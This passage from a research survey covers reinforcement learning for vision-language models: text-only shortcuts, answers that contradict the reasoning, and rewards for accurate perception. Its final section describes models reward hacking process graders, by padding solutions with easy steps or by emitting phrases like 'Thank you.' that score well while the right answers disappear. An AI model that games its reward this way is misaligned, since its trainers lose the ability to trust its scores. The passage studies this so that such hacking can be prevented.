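On BLINK, a test of visual perception, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without, and guessing would score 37.7%. After correcting for guessing, the model keeps 27% of its accuracy without images, compared with 83% before the correction. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, it keeps 66% after the correction and 85% before. The model can therefore answer far more questions from the text alone on MathVerse than on BLINK.

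Ye and colleagues took these measurements before they trained the model, so their outcome reward didn't cause the weakness. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested ten models before applying its remedy. When given blank or unrelated images, the models still answered between 45% and 88% of the time. The paper attributes this to ordinary training, which never teaches a model how to respond to such images. Asadi and colleagues tested only finished commercial models, so their results can't show whether reinforcement learning made the problem better or worse.

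### Training on blank images

One way to find out what a model learns from images during training is to take them away. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a plain grey rectangle, a text description or nothing at all. Before training, the model got 17.5% of test problems right with the diagrams and 6.8% without them. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

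| Shown in training | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested without |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | +23.8 | +3.6 |
| Text descriptions | +17.1 | +3.7 |
| No image | +13.7 | +4.4 |
| Grey rectangles | +12.5 | +3.2 |

The model trained on grey rectangles improved about half as much as the one trained on real diagrams. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 78%. Grey rectangles can't teach a model to read diagrams, so it presumably got better at geometry and at producing answers, then applied this to the real diagrams in the test. Better formatting can't fully explain the improvement, because the model trained on grey rectangles still improved about half as much on questions where the untrained model had already given a usable answer.

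The last column shows that the trained models still needed the diagrams. The model trained on real diagrams scored 41.3% with them and 10.4% without. Gao and colleagues report much less reliance on images in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on other visual questions. On the same geometry test, it scored 40.2% with images and 34.1% without. Removing the images lowered its average over six benchmarks only from 62.0% to 58.3%, and slightly raised the average when the model was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They conclude that training turns models into "blind reasoners".

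That conclusion is doubtful because Gao and colleagues don't report how the model did without images before training, so they can't show that training changed anything. One response that the model supposedly wrote without an image also contains the correct values of several bars in the missing chart. The model may have memorised the chart, or something may have gone wrong in the experiment. Ye and colleagues' result is more reliable because they compared the same model before and after training and repeated each condition three times.

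Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, also found large gains from training without usable images. They wrote four versions of each physics problem, ranging from entirely text to entirely image. Training Qwen3-VL-4B with real images raised its accuracy from 9.9% to 18.3% on the text version and from 6.4% to 10.8% on the image version. Training with black images instead raised it more, to 20.9% and 13.0% respectively.

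During training with real images, the accuracy gap between the text and image versions grew from 3.5 points to 7.5. Both scores rose, so the relative change was smaller. Accuracy on the image version fell from 65% to 59% of accuracy on the text version.

Xiang and colleagues then deleted parts of the training questions to see what the model was learning from. Training with black images raised the MathVerse score by as much as 26.6 points when they removed a quarter of the text, but the gain almost disappeared when they removed all of it. Answer options were a noticeable source of shortcuts in maths, but no single part of the text explained the gains in physics. Training with real images was clearly better than training with black images on some physics benchmarks.

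Much larger models also do worse when they have to get information from an image. Xiang and colleagues tested 15 models, which averaged 49.2% accuracy on the text version and 35.8% on the image version. The largest drop came when the values moved from the text into the diagram. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 74.0% to 46.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 71.0% to 66.5%. High-school students did about equally well on both versions.

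### What happens to perception as training continues

Ye and colleagues tested perception more directly by making pairs of images that differed in one fact. Each pair had the same question but different answers, and a model scored only if it got both right. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice, so it always fails.

After 100 steps of geometry training, the 3-billion-parameter model was about 14 percentage points better at reading the value of a point marked by an arrow, whether it had trained on real diagrams or grey rectangles. It was hardly any better at finding a point by name. In two longer runs with real diagrams, Ye and colleagues also trained the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image. After 400 steps of outcome training, accuracy on geometry problems had risen from 17.5% to about 44%, but accuracy at finding named points had fallen from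 45.5% to about 41%. In a shorter run, the larger model's accuracy at finding named points rose by 3.5 percentage points.

An earlier and better-known study, *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), compared eight reasoning VLMs from other developers with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five benchmarks of visual perception. Outcome training may not be the main cause, because models trained only by reinforcement learning did worse than the originals but better than models that had first learned to imitate written reasoning. On the study's own perception questions, four 7-billion-parameter models trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 62%, and two with the imitation stage averaged 57%.

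Liu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning draws a model's attention away from the image. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token, including those that represent the image, when it writes the next one. The reasoning models gave less weight to the image and more to the instructions than the original models did, and the weight on the image fell further as the reasoning got longer. In one example, a model asked whether a picture contained a grey wall answered correctly after reasoning for a normal length, but incorrectly when made to reason for longer.

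To control the length of reasoning, they averaged the model's internal activity during long and short traces and took the difference, *d*. Adding a multiple of *d* to the activity made the model reason for longer, and subtracting it made the model stop sooner. Accuracy on perception questions first rose and then fell as reasoning lengthened, and forcing the model to skip its reasoning also lowered accuracy. Perception questions therefore benefited from a moderate amount of reasoning, though generally less than maths problems needed.

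This evidence has two weaknesses. First, changing a model's internal activity may affect more than the length of its reasoning, although capping the number of tokens or prompting the model to continue produced a similar rise and fall. Second, Liu and colleagues did not train any of the models, which differed in both their data and their training methods, and they describe their conclusions about training data as observational.

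### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Even when a model reads the image correctly, its final answer may not follow from its reasoning. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, give an example in which the reasoning derives X = −11 but the answer box contains 10. Since 10 is correct, the response earns the full outcome reward.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on ViRL, a collection of visual questions, and tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. A judge model checked whether the conclusion of each reasoning trace matched the boxed final answer. When only the final answer was rewarded, mismatches rose from 6% of responses at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Accuracy rose from 49.0% before training to 53.6%, but right answers that the reasoning didn't support rose almost as much, from 1.7% to 6.2% of all responses. The share of answers that were both right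 and consistent with the reasoning peaked at about 51% early in training, then fell back to its starting level.

Training made inconsistent responses more common, even though about two-thirds of them had wrong answers and earned no reward. A likely reason is that when the reasoning arrives at a value that isn't among the options, boxing that value earns nothing, while guessing an option may earn the reward. In multiple-choice questions, Jia and colleagues found that the model typically switched to a different option at the end, or to the nearest one. About a third of its inconsistent answers to these questions were right.

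Their remedy is to compare the right answers with each other. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, reads all the responses to a question that have the right answer and ranks them by the quality of their reasoning, allowing ties. If there are K of them, a response ranked above b others and tied with c others scores

s = (b + c/2)/(K − 1)

and its reward is 1 + s − (the average s). Wrong answers still get 0, and if only one response is right, it gets 1.

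Suppose four of eight responses, A to D, are right, and the judge ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Under an outcome reward, all four would get an advantage of +1. With the ranking, A gets +1.79, B and C get +0.89, and D gets 0, so training no longer reinforces D. Even when all eight responses are right, the ranking can make the best ones more likely and the worst less likely.

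Jia and colleagues compared this with two other ways of scoring the reasoning. In one, a process reward model scored each step, and in the other, gpt-oss-20b scored each response individually.

| Training | Right | Right, but inconsistent | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Outcome reward | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With process reward model | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
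| With separate scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Groupwise ranking did best overall and on four of the five benchmarks. It reduced inconsistency to about 3% of all responses, below the 5% before training. It needs only one call to the judge per question instead of one per response, and its rewards varied less when Jia and colleagues repeated the judging. The formula for turning ranks into rewards mattered little, as three alternatives gave between 53% and 55% of answers that were both right and consistent.

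However, the judge that ranks the responses isn't given the image, so it would miss the error in the response that misread the sales of Birch and Cedar. Groupwise ranking can make a model's answer agree with its reasoning, but it can't directly reward reading the chart correctly. For this reason, methods such as PEARL and Vision-SR1 reward perception separately.

The rise to 19% may also be unusually large. In a second comparison, Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model on ViRL with an outcome reward, and inconsistency ended at only 8.2%. In that run, the share of answers that were both right and consistent rose from 47.2% to 49.9%. Training on GSM8K, which has no images, reduced inconsistency from 5.0% to 3.4%. The judge also sometimes made mistakes, such as when the options appeared only in the image and it couldn't match the reasoning to a letter. Outcome training can clearly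 make a model's answers inconsistent with its reasoning, but how often this happens depends heavily on the run and the training data.

### When an outcome reward teaches a model to look

Several studies have found that outcome rewards improve perception. The most detailed, *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), tests perception separately with 926 new geometry problems, each accompanied by about seven simple questions, such as which angle measures 50°. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on these questions than the models they were trained from, especially if they had first learned to reason from text. They also gave more consistent answers when the researchers rotated or relabelled the diagrams.

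This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that inference improves more, but the tests differ. Chung and colleagues asked about one fact at a time, while Wu and colleagues required a perfect transcription of a whole puzzle. Chung and colleagues also compared released models, so differences in training data could explain some of the improvement.

Outcome rewards can also teach perception better than imitation does. In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), a model rewarded for right answers to perception questions averaged 77.2% on visual tests, compared with 75.7% for one trained to imitate image captions. *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (2025) found that reinforcement learning beat imitation on a range of visual tasks, though encouraging longer thinking could hurt performance on simple ones.

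Reinforcement learning may improve how a model uses visual information rather than how well it perceives the image. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) measured how much visual information simple classifiers could extract from different parts of a model during training. The amount stayed about the same in the vision encoder but rose in the language layers.

Ye and colleagues showed that the choice of training questions can decide whether an outcome reward teaches a model to use the image. They generated plots of labelled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The wording doesn't reveal the answer, so guessing almost never succeeds. Looking at the plot succeeds far more often, so training should favour it, just as it favours a shortcut when the shortcut works more often.

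The 7-billion-parameter model was trained with ordinary GRPO on plots with 8 or 12 points and rewarded for the right answer and format. Its accuracy on new plots with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. The vision encoder was frozen throughout, so the whole gain came from changes to the language model. A model trained for 30 steps on grey rectangles made essentially no progress, although the same procedure had worked well on ordinary geometry problems.

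In another test, Ye and colleagues kept the images but added captions that let the model work out the answer. The model earned almost the full reward in training. But when tested without captions after 30 steps, it had gained only 12 points on the harder plots, compared with 32 for the model trained on images alone.

Developers may not need to replace all their training data to get this benefit. When Ye and colleagues used plots of this kind for a third of the training questions, the model's score on the 20-point plots rose by 27.5 points, and it stayed about as accurate as before on ordinary visual questions. Training only on the plots raised that score by 33 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 51% to 42%. Training only on ordinary questions raised accuracy on them to 55%, but the model got no better at finding points in the plots.

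## Rewarding accurate perception in vision-language models

A model can answer many visual questions correctly without reading the image accurately. For example, the response that misread the bars for Birch and Cedar still ranked the shops correctly. To discourage misreadings, a developer has to check what the model says about the image as well as its answer. This is hard to automate because training data usually includes the right answer to each question but not a list of what the image shows.

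Researchers have tried to address this by asking the model extra questions about the image, testing whether the original question can be answered from the model's description alone, and having another model look for errors in the reasoning. Nearly all the methods below use GRPO or a close variant on fairly small Qwen models, so they differ mainly in the reward.

### Questions about the image

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called PEARL. For each training problem, GPT-4.1 wrote a checklist of simple questions about the visual facts needed to solve it. The answers are short, such as a number or a label, so a program can check them. For the bar chart, the checklist might ask how much each shop sold, with the answers 62, 48 and 35.

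In each training step, the model answers the whole checklist five times without writing any reasoning. Each attempt earns the share of questions it gets right, and R is the average over the five attempts. PEARL trains the model on these attempts directly. It also uses R to control how much the model learns from the original problem. If R is 0, the model skips the problem. Otherwise it writes reasoned responses as usual, and the training objective is

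J = J_GRPO(A_reasoning × min(R, 0.5)) + 0.1 × J_GRPO(A_perception)

where each J_GRPO is the usual GRPO objective with the advantages in brackets.

This test is lenient, since a single right answer in any of the five attempts passes it. But when R is low, the update is small. Suppose the model gets 6 of its 15 answers about the chart right, so R is 0.4. A response with the right ranking then gets an advantage of +0.52 instead of +1.29, and one with the wrong ranking gets −0.31 instead of −0.77.

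PEARL's weakness is that it doesn't penalise a misreading in the reasoning itself. The model answers the checklist separately from its reasoning, so every response to the problem gets the same multiplier. The response that misread two bars gets +0.52, as much as a response that read all three correctly. PEARL does teach the model to read images better in general, and it makes the model learn less from problems whose images it can't yet read.

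PEARL improved accuracy by a few points. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's averages on six visual reasoning benchmarks as Zhang and colleagues added each part of the method:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1% |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 44.2% |
| Checklist training added | 45.8% |
| Different question filter, no penalty for drifting from the original model | 46.7% |
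| Skipping and multiplier added (full PEARL) | 47.9% |

Some of the gain over GRPO has little to do with perception. DAPO, which also filters questions and has no drift penalty, reached 45.1% with an outcome reward, so about 2.8 points is a fairer estimate of the benefit of rewarding perception than 3.7. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 6.6 points over GRPO on MathVerse, but its results table shows 4.4.

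Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on checklist questions for Geometry3K raised its average from 40.1% to 42.4%, nearly as high as the 43.0% from ordinary outcome training on the problems themselves. The 3-billion-parameter model gained much less from checklists alone. Longer checklists, based on a detailed description of each image, did worse than short ones tied to the problem (45.5% compared with 47.9%).

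PEARL also helped a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, raising its average from 62.0% to 63.5%, while GRPO lowered it to 61.1%. However, Zhang and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which they acknowledge is strict for a model that tends to reason at length.

None of these comparisons used a hallucination benchmark. The nearest evidence is the paper's analysis of failures on WeMath, a set of visual maths problems, which sorted them into perception errors and reasoning errors. GRPO substantially reduced the reasoning errors but left the number of perception errors almost unchanged, while PEARL reduced both. This supports the complaint that an outcome reward does little for perception. But the analysis covers only failures, so it can't show how often a model reached a right answer by misreading the image.

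### A description that has to replace the image

Writing checklists requires a strong outside model. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, had the policy test itself instead. The model first sees the image and the question, and writes a description, some reasoning and an answer. It then gets only the question and its own description, and answers again. Apart from a small reward for format, there are two rewards:

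- answer reward: 1 if the first answer is right, otherwise 0
- description reward: 1 if the second answer is right, otherwise 0

Each reward has its own mean and standard deviation, which give two separate sets of advantages, and the two count equally in the update.

A description of the chart that left out Cedar would probably lead to a wrong second answer and earn nothing, so the reward discourages omissions. But the description "Ash sold 62, Birch sold 55 and Cedar sold 20" would earn 1, because the ranking it implies is right. A description with no sales figures, such as "The shops, from most sales to fewest, are Ash, Birch and Cedar", would also earn 1.

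A description can therefore pass by containing the answer. The model sees the question before it writes the description and is told to include enough detail to lead to the correct answer. If every description stated the model's answer, the description reward would repeat the answer reward. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer before running their sufficiency test for text puzzles, but Vision-SR1's second prompt includes the whole description. Even an empty description could pass if the model could guess the answer from the question's wording.

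It is also unclear how much the description reward teaches the model to describe images. In the paper's formulas, the advantage computed from this reward applies to the text the model writes in the second pass, but it writes the description in the first. That would mainly teach the model to reason from a description. Li and colleagues do say their method implicitly rewards text-only reasoning, and Vision-SR1 beat outcome training by about 2.6 points on MATH-500, which has no images.

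Vision-SR1 was compared with an outcome reward on seven benchmarks, using the same 47,000 training examples for both. One of the benchmarks, HallusionBench, asks yes-or-no questions designed to catch models that ignore or misinterpret an image.

| Starting model | Average of seven benchmarks, outcome reward → Vision-SR1 | HallusionBench, outcome reward → Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.1% → 48.8% | 67.4% → 68.3% |
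| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7% → 52.2% | 66.6% → 68.9% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 46.0% → 49.5% | 74.3% → 75.6% |

The gains are consistent but small. The outcome reward alone had a much larger effect on HallusionBench, raising the smallest model's score from 27.1% to 67.4%. As on HaluEval-QA, some of that rise probably came from the model learning to give a usable answer.

Li and colleagues also tried to measure how often the model answers without relying on what it saw. Their "language shortcut rate" is the share of all responses in which the answer is right but another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can't reach it from the description. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the seven published rates average about 8.7% both with and without the description reward. The paper prints averages of 9.8% and 10.1%, which don't match those rates. For the smaller model, the published rates average 8.4% with the reward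 and 9.1% without it.

This measure has the same weakness as the reward because it doesn't count a description that states the answer as a shortcut. The evidence that Vision-SR1 makes descriptions more faithful is therefore weak. The method does need only modest extra computation. Twenty training steps took about 13 hours instead of 10.5, and no second model was needed.

### Finding the false statements

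PEARL and Vision-SR1 can both reinforce the response with the misread bars as strongly as an accurate one. A grader that compares the response with the image could tell them apart. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained such a grader, called Perceval, in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*. It takes the image, the question and a response, and copies out word for word any statement that the image doesn't support. They created its training examples by having Gemini 2.5 Pro check a smaller model's responses, mostly to questions about finding particular objects in large images.

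During the policy's training, Perceval changes the advantage of the words it flags:

A′ = A − α|A|

All other words keep the advantage A. The best setting was α = 0.1. If Perceval flagged the figures for Birch and Cedar, those words would get +1.16 and the rest of the response would get +1.29. In a response with a wrong ranking, flagged words would get −0.85 and the rest −0.77.

So when a response has the right answer, training still reinforces a false statement in it, only 10% less strongly than the surrounding words. Li and Ng's fact-checking method, FSPO, would have reversed the sign of the statement's advantage, but here even the maximum penalty, α = 1, would only reduce the advantage to zero.

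Too large a penalty also made results worse. On V*, a test of finding small objects in detailed images, the 3-billion-parameter policy scored 80.1% with no penalty, 83.2% at α = 0.1 and 78.5% at α = 0.3. Min and colleagues attribute this to Perceval flagging whole phrases, so that a heavy penalty also falls on harmless words such as "the". Incorrect flags could have a similar effect.

In one example, the question is whether a blue truck is to the left or right of a white vehicle. The model trained with plain GRPO immediately answered that the truck was on the left. The model trained with Perceval first located the white vehicle, near a building with a red roof, and then correctly placed the truck to its right.

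V* has only 191 questions, so the gain over GRPO was six more correct answers for the 3-billion-parameter model and four more for the 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose by 1.7 and 1.1 points, respectively. Both models also gained about 3 points on a benchmark of competition maths with diagrams, although Min and colleagues used Perceval only on perception questions and trained on maths with ordinary GRPO.

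Their only measure of hallucination is the share of responses that Perceval itself flags, which fell early in training and then levelled off. They take the levelling off as a sign that the policy hadn't learned to deceive the grader, but a policy that had learned to avoid only the errors Perceval can detect could produce the same curve. Human checks or a different grader would be more convincing.

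Better evidence for Perceval comes from using it after training. When it flagged an error, the program cut the response just before the error and had the model continue from there. With up to 16 attempts, the smaller model scored 89.5% on V*, compared with 85.9% when it took the most common of 16 answers. The flags must therefore contain useful information about where responses go wrong.

### Rewarding steps without a grader

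Training a grader like Perceval takes labelled examples, and running it adds a second model to training. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PDCR*, used the policy's own probabilities instead. After each step of the reasoning, they measured how probable the model considered the known right answer. A step's gain is

g = log(probability after the step) − log(probability before it)

For each step, an earlier method called PACR added up the gains from that step onwards, giving later gains less weight, and then rescaled the totals for all steps together to run from 0 to 1. Yoon and colleagues argue that this works badly for images because only about 31% of steps describe what the model sees, so the textual steps mostly determine the scale. For example, suppose the totals for textual steps range from −1 to 3 and those for visual steps from 0.2 to 0.4. On a shared scale, every visual step would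 score between 0.30 and 0.35, so the best reading of the image would score barely higher than the worst. PDCR rescales the two groups separately, so the visual steps also range from 0 to 1, and then adds the result to the usual outcome advantage.

PDCR separates the groups by comparing how probable each step is given the real image and given a blank white one. Steps that are much more probable with the real image count as visual, and a standard clustering method sets the cut-off. The resulting classifications agreed with labels from a GPT model 76% of the time.

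PDCR doesn't check whether a visual step is true. Suppose the model initially gives the right ranking of the shops a one-in-six chance, and the false figures for Birch and Cedar raise this to 90%. The gain is log(0.9 × 6), about 1.69, and accurate figures that raised the probability equally would produce the same gain. The blank-image test wouldn't catch the error either, because a misreading can be far more probable with the chart than without it.

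Yoon and colleagues used the same 47,000 examples as Vision-SR1 and averaged accuracy over the same seven benchmarks:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 43.6% | 51.5% |
| PACR (one scale for all steps) | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| PDCR with steps sorted at random | 44.1% | 52.3% |
| PDCR | 45.2% | 52.9% |

About half of the gain over GRPO came from rewarding confidence at all, and the rest from separating the steps. The effect on hallucination was mixed. The larger model scored 68.4% on HallusionBench, up from 66.6% with GRPO, but the smaller one scored 61.8%, down from 62.6%. Each training step took roughly 1.5 times as much compute as with GRPO, or slightly more, although the trained models wrote shorter traces.

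### A verdict on the whole trace

A grader's score can also set how much reward a correct answer earns. Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *V-tableR1*, did this for images of tables, where a model can identify the exact cell it is reading. They first trained the policy to write down cell positions, such as row 14, column 4. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter critic on valid reasoning traces and on damaged copies in which another model had altered positions and values. The critic learned to score traces from 0 to 1, giving lower scores for more serious damage.

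Let f be a format score between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns f, whatever the critic thinks of the trace. A right answer in a usable format earns

- f + 1 + α if the critic's score is above an upper threshold
- f + 1 + α × (the critic's score) if it is between the thresholds
- f + β if it is below the lower threshold

For illustration, let f = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8. In a group of four responses, the rewards and advantages might be:

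| Response | Critic's score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound trace | 0.9 | 2.5 | +1.14 |
| Right answer, minor flaw | 0.6 | 2.3 | +0.84 |
| Right answer, wrong cells | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.84 |
| Wrong answer | Any | 1.0 | −1.14 |

Training now makes the lucky answer less likely, which Perceval's penalty can't do. But the critic's score makes no difference when the answer is wrong, so a response with the right cells but an arithmetic error gets no more reward than one with invented figures.

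In one example from the paper, the models had to find an American football player's total rushing yards in a table of his record over eleven seasons. The untrained model gave 4,911, his receiving total. The trained model located row 14, column 4 and gave the right answer, 8,189. An outcome reward would also have penalised the untrained model's wrong answer. The critic matters when a model reads the wrong cells but still gets the right answer, which is more likely when there are few possible answers.

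This may explain why the critic helped more when the model judged whether a table supports a statement than when it answered questions about the table. Jiang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with and without the critic, keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. The critic raised average accuracy by 3.0 points (from 83.1% to 86.1%) on the first task and by 1.7 points (from 49.3% to 51.0%) on the second. The abstract's much larger gain of up to 10.6 points compares the final model with one trained only by imitation, so it also includes the benefit of ordinary outcome training.

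GPT-5 rated the reasoning in responses to 1,000 test questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating for visual grounding was 3.8, up from 2.3 for the original Qwen model, and the rating for the accuracy of intermediate steps was 3.4, up from 2.8. The original model had never learned to write cell positions, so the imitation stage may account for much of the rise. Tables are also an unusually easy case because they have rows and columns to cite, which photographs lack. The critic has to read each response and is at least eight times the size of the policies it trained.

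*Genesis* (2026) applies a rubric to a wider range of images. Its training data consists of edited images, many of them altered so that the right answer changes, each with a reference solution that describes the scene before reasoning about it. The reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × (answer) + w₂ × (rubric) + w₃ × (format)

The answer has the largest weight, and the format has the smallest. The rubric score combines judgements of whether each step follows from what came before, how much of the reference solution the response covers, and whether the steps are consistent with each other.

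One training problem shows six objects and asks how many are left after removing the large rubber spheres and the big shiny cylinders. The answer is four. With weights of 0.6 for the answer, 0.3 for the reasoning rubric and 0.1 for the format, a response with the right answer, the proper format and half marks on the rubric would earn 0.85. A response with a wrong answer but full marks on the rubric and format would earn 0.4.

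The judge is Qwen3-32B, a text model that, like the judge in groupwise ranking, never sees the image. If a response called the grey cube blue, the judge could detect the error only by comparing the response with the reference solution. A model from Google's Gemini family wrote the reference solutions, so if it misdescribed a scene, the reward would favour responses that repeated the mistake.

With the same data and optimiser, the rubric raised the 32-billion-parameter model's scores on seven benchmarks by 0 to 2.2 points over an answer-only reward. The headline gains look much larger because their baseline is the original model. *Genesis* reports a rise of 18.6 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, but training with the answer-only reward produced all except 0.05 points of that rise. Most of the improvement probably came from the new training data.

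The hallucination results are also relative to the original models. Scores on HallusionBench rose by 1.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and fell by 0.4 for the largest. The paper also introduces a benchmark, UNREAL, whose scenes contradict common sense so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge. The largest model's score on UNREAL rose only from 24.3% to 25.7%, a difference of about eight of the 600 questions.

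### Planting an error to find

All of these methods have to judge whether what the model wrote about an image is good enough. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by planting a known error for the model to find. GPT-4 changed one short phrase, such as an object, a colour or a number, in each of a set of human-written captions of about 200 words. The model sees the image and the altered caption, and has to quote the wrong phrase. A program compares the quotation with the planted error. A correct answer earns a reward of 0.9, and the correct format earns another 0.1.

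This is still an outcome reward, but the answer is now a judgement about the image. A lucky guess is unlikely because a caption contains so many phrases. The matching rule accepts extra words copied from around the error, so taken literally, it would accept the whole caption. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this possible loophole, since the 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 21.9% to 35.6% on a separate test that required an exact match.

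The training made both models worse at some kinds of perception. On the same test, the smaller model's success at finding errors in quoted text fell from 45.6% to 21.5%, and the 72-billion-parameter model's fell from 54.4% to 25.3%. Both also got worse at finding spatial errors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the types of error in the training data.

They measured hallucination in the models' own captions with CHAIR, which counts objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. The share of captions with at least one such object fell from 28.0% to 25.2% for the smaller model and from 26.4% to 21.0% for the larger one. Average accuracy on eight other benchmarks rose by 2.4 and 3.4 points. All these comparisons are with the original models, so they don't show whether ViCrit works better than an outcome reward on ordinary visual questions.

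### How the methods compare

In this table, changes in accuracy are in percentage points compared with an outcome reward, except where it says otherwise.

| Method | What it checks | Who checks | Extra cost | Accuracy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Answers to separate questions about the image | A program, with questions from GPT-4.1 | Writing checklists; a second set of responses | +3.7 (7B) | No benchmark; fewer perception errors among failures |
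| Vision-SR1 | Whether the description is enough to answer from | The policy | About 24% more training time | +1.5 to +3.5 | HallusionBench +0.9 to +2.3 |
| Perceval | Statements about the image | A trained grader | Training the grader; running it on perception questions | +1.1 to +1.7 | Only the grader's own flag rate |
| PDCR | Whether each step makes the right answer more probable | The policy | About 1.5 times the cost per step | +1.4 to +1.6 | HallusionBench −0.8 (3B), +1.8 (7B) |
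| V-tableR1 | Cell positions, values and logic | A 32B critic that sees the table | Training the critic; running it on every response | +1.7 and +3.0 (2B) | GPT-5's grounding ratings, against the original model |
| Genesis | Logic, and agreement with a reference solution | A 32B text model that doesn't see the image | Writing solutions; judging every response | 0 to +2.2 (32B) | HallusionBench −0.4 to +1.3, against the original models |
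| ViCrit | Whether the model finds a planted error | A program | Altering captions | +2.4 and +3.4, against the original models | Captions with false objects −2.8 and −5.4 points, against the original models |

The methods can't be reliably ranked by their reported accuracy, because the papers used different training data and benchmarks. Vision-SR1 did better than an outcome reward in Li and colleagues' own tests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it did worse than GRPO at 7 billion parameters (an average of 42.1% against 44.2%) but better at 3 billion (37.2% against 34.8%).

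The hallucination figures are even harder to compare. HallusionBench measures accuracy on yes-or-no questions, so a model could score better while still misdescribing images in its reasoning. CHAIR counts false objects in captions, not in reasoning. To test whether a perception reward reduces the errors that an outcome reward misses, researchers would have to train the same model with each reward, collect the responses with right answers and compare their statements with the images. Li and colleagues' shortcut rate is the closest measure to this, and it didn't change for the larger Qwen model.

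## How process rewards are exploited and kept in check

Training against a grader reinforces whatever the grader scores highly, including text that isn't sound reasoning. A policy can get undeserved step scores by writing steps that have the layout and phrasing of a good solution but not the substance. It can add easy steps, such as restating the question, if each one increases the reward. It can also drift towards text unlike the grader's training data, where the scores may mean very little.

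### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with the sum of the rewards that follow it, and the PRM version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* sums step scores in the same way. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this summing is the main cause of reward hacking.

Suppose a grader scores each step from −1 to 1. One response to the triangle question is the correct three-step solution. Another restates the question, notes that the base is 6, notes that the height is 4, states a plan to use the area formula, and then gives the area as 6 × 4 = 24.

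| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, answer 12 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Padded, answer 24 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.6 | 3.0 | −0.6 |

The wrong solution gets the higher total because its four harmless steps outweigh its one bad step. Each step is credited with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps, so the steps in this padded solution get 3.0, 2.1, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.6. Training then makes the preamble much more likely and the attempt at an answer less likely.

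The same thing happened in a real training example. A response to a problem about rotating a complex number had three planning steps followed by six solution steps. When the rewards were summed, the planning steps got +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and all six solution steps got negative values. The model learned to plan without solving the problem.

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the weakest step instead. If step w has the lowest score, r_w, then

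credit for step t = r_w if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The sound solution now beats the padded one by 0.8 to −0.6, and all five steps of the padded solution get −0.6. Easy steps no longer help because they can't raise the minimum. (In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation to this rule.)

Cheng and colleagues trained a grader on Lightman and colleagues' human labels and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the weakest-step rule and no answer checks, accuracy reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for an ordinary outcome reward. PURE needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

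But PURE only delayed the hacking. At about step 270, the process reward rose while the number of right answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score doesn't reflect whether a solution follows, and these phrases contain no false step to lower the minimum score. Hacking eventually occurred in every run that relied on the grader alone.

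Checking answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that increase came from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average was 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for the outcome reward. Two other starting models improved more evenly across the benchmarks.

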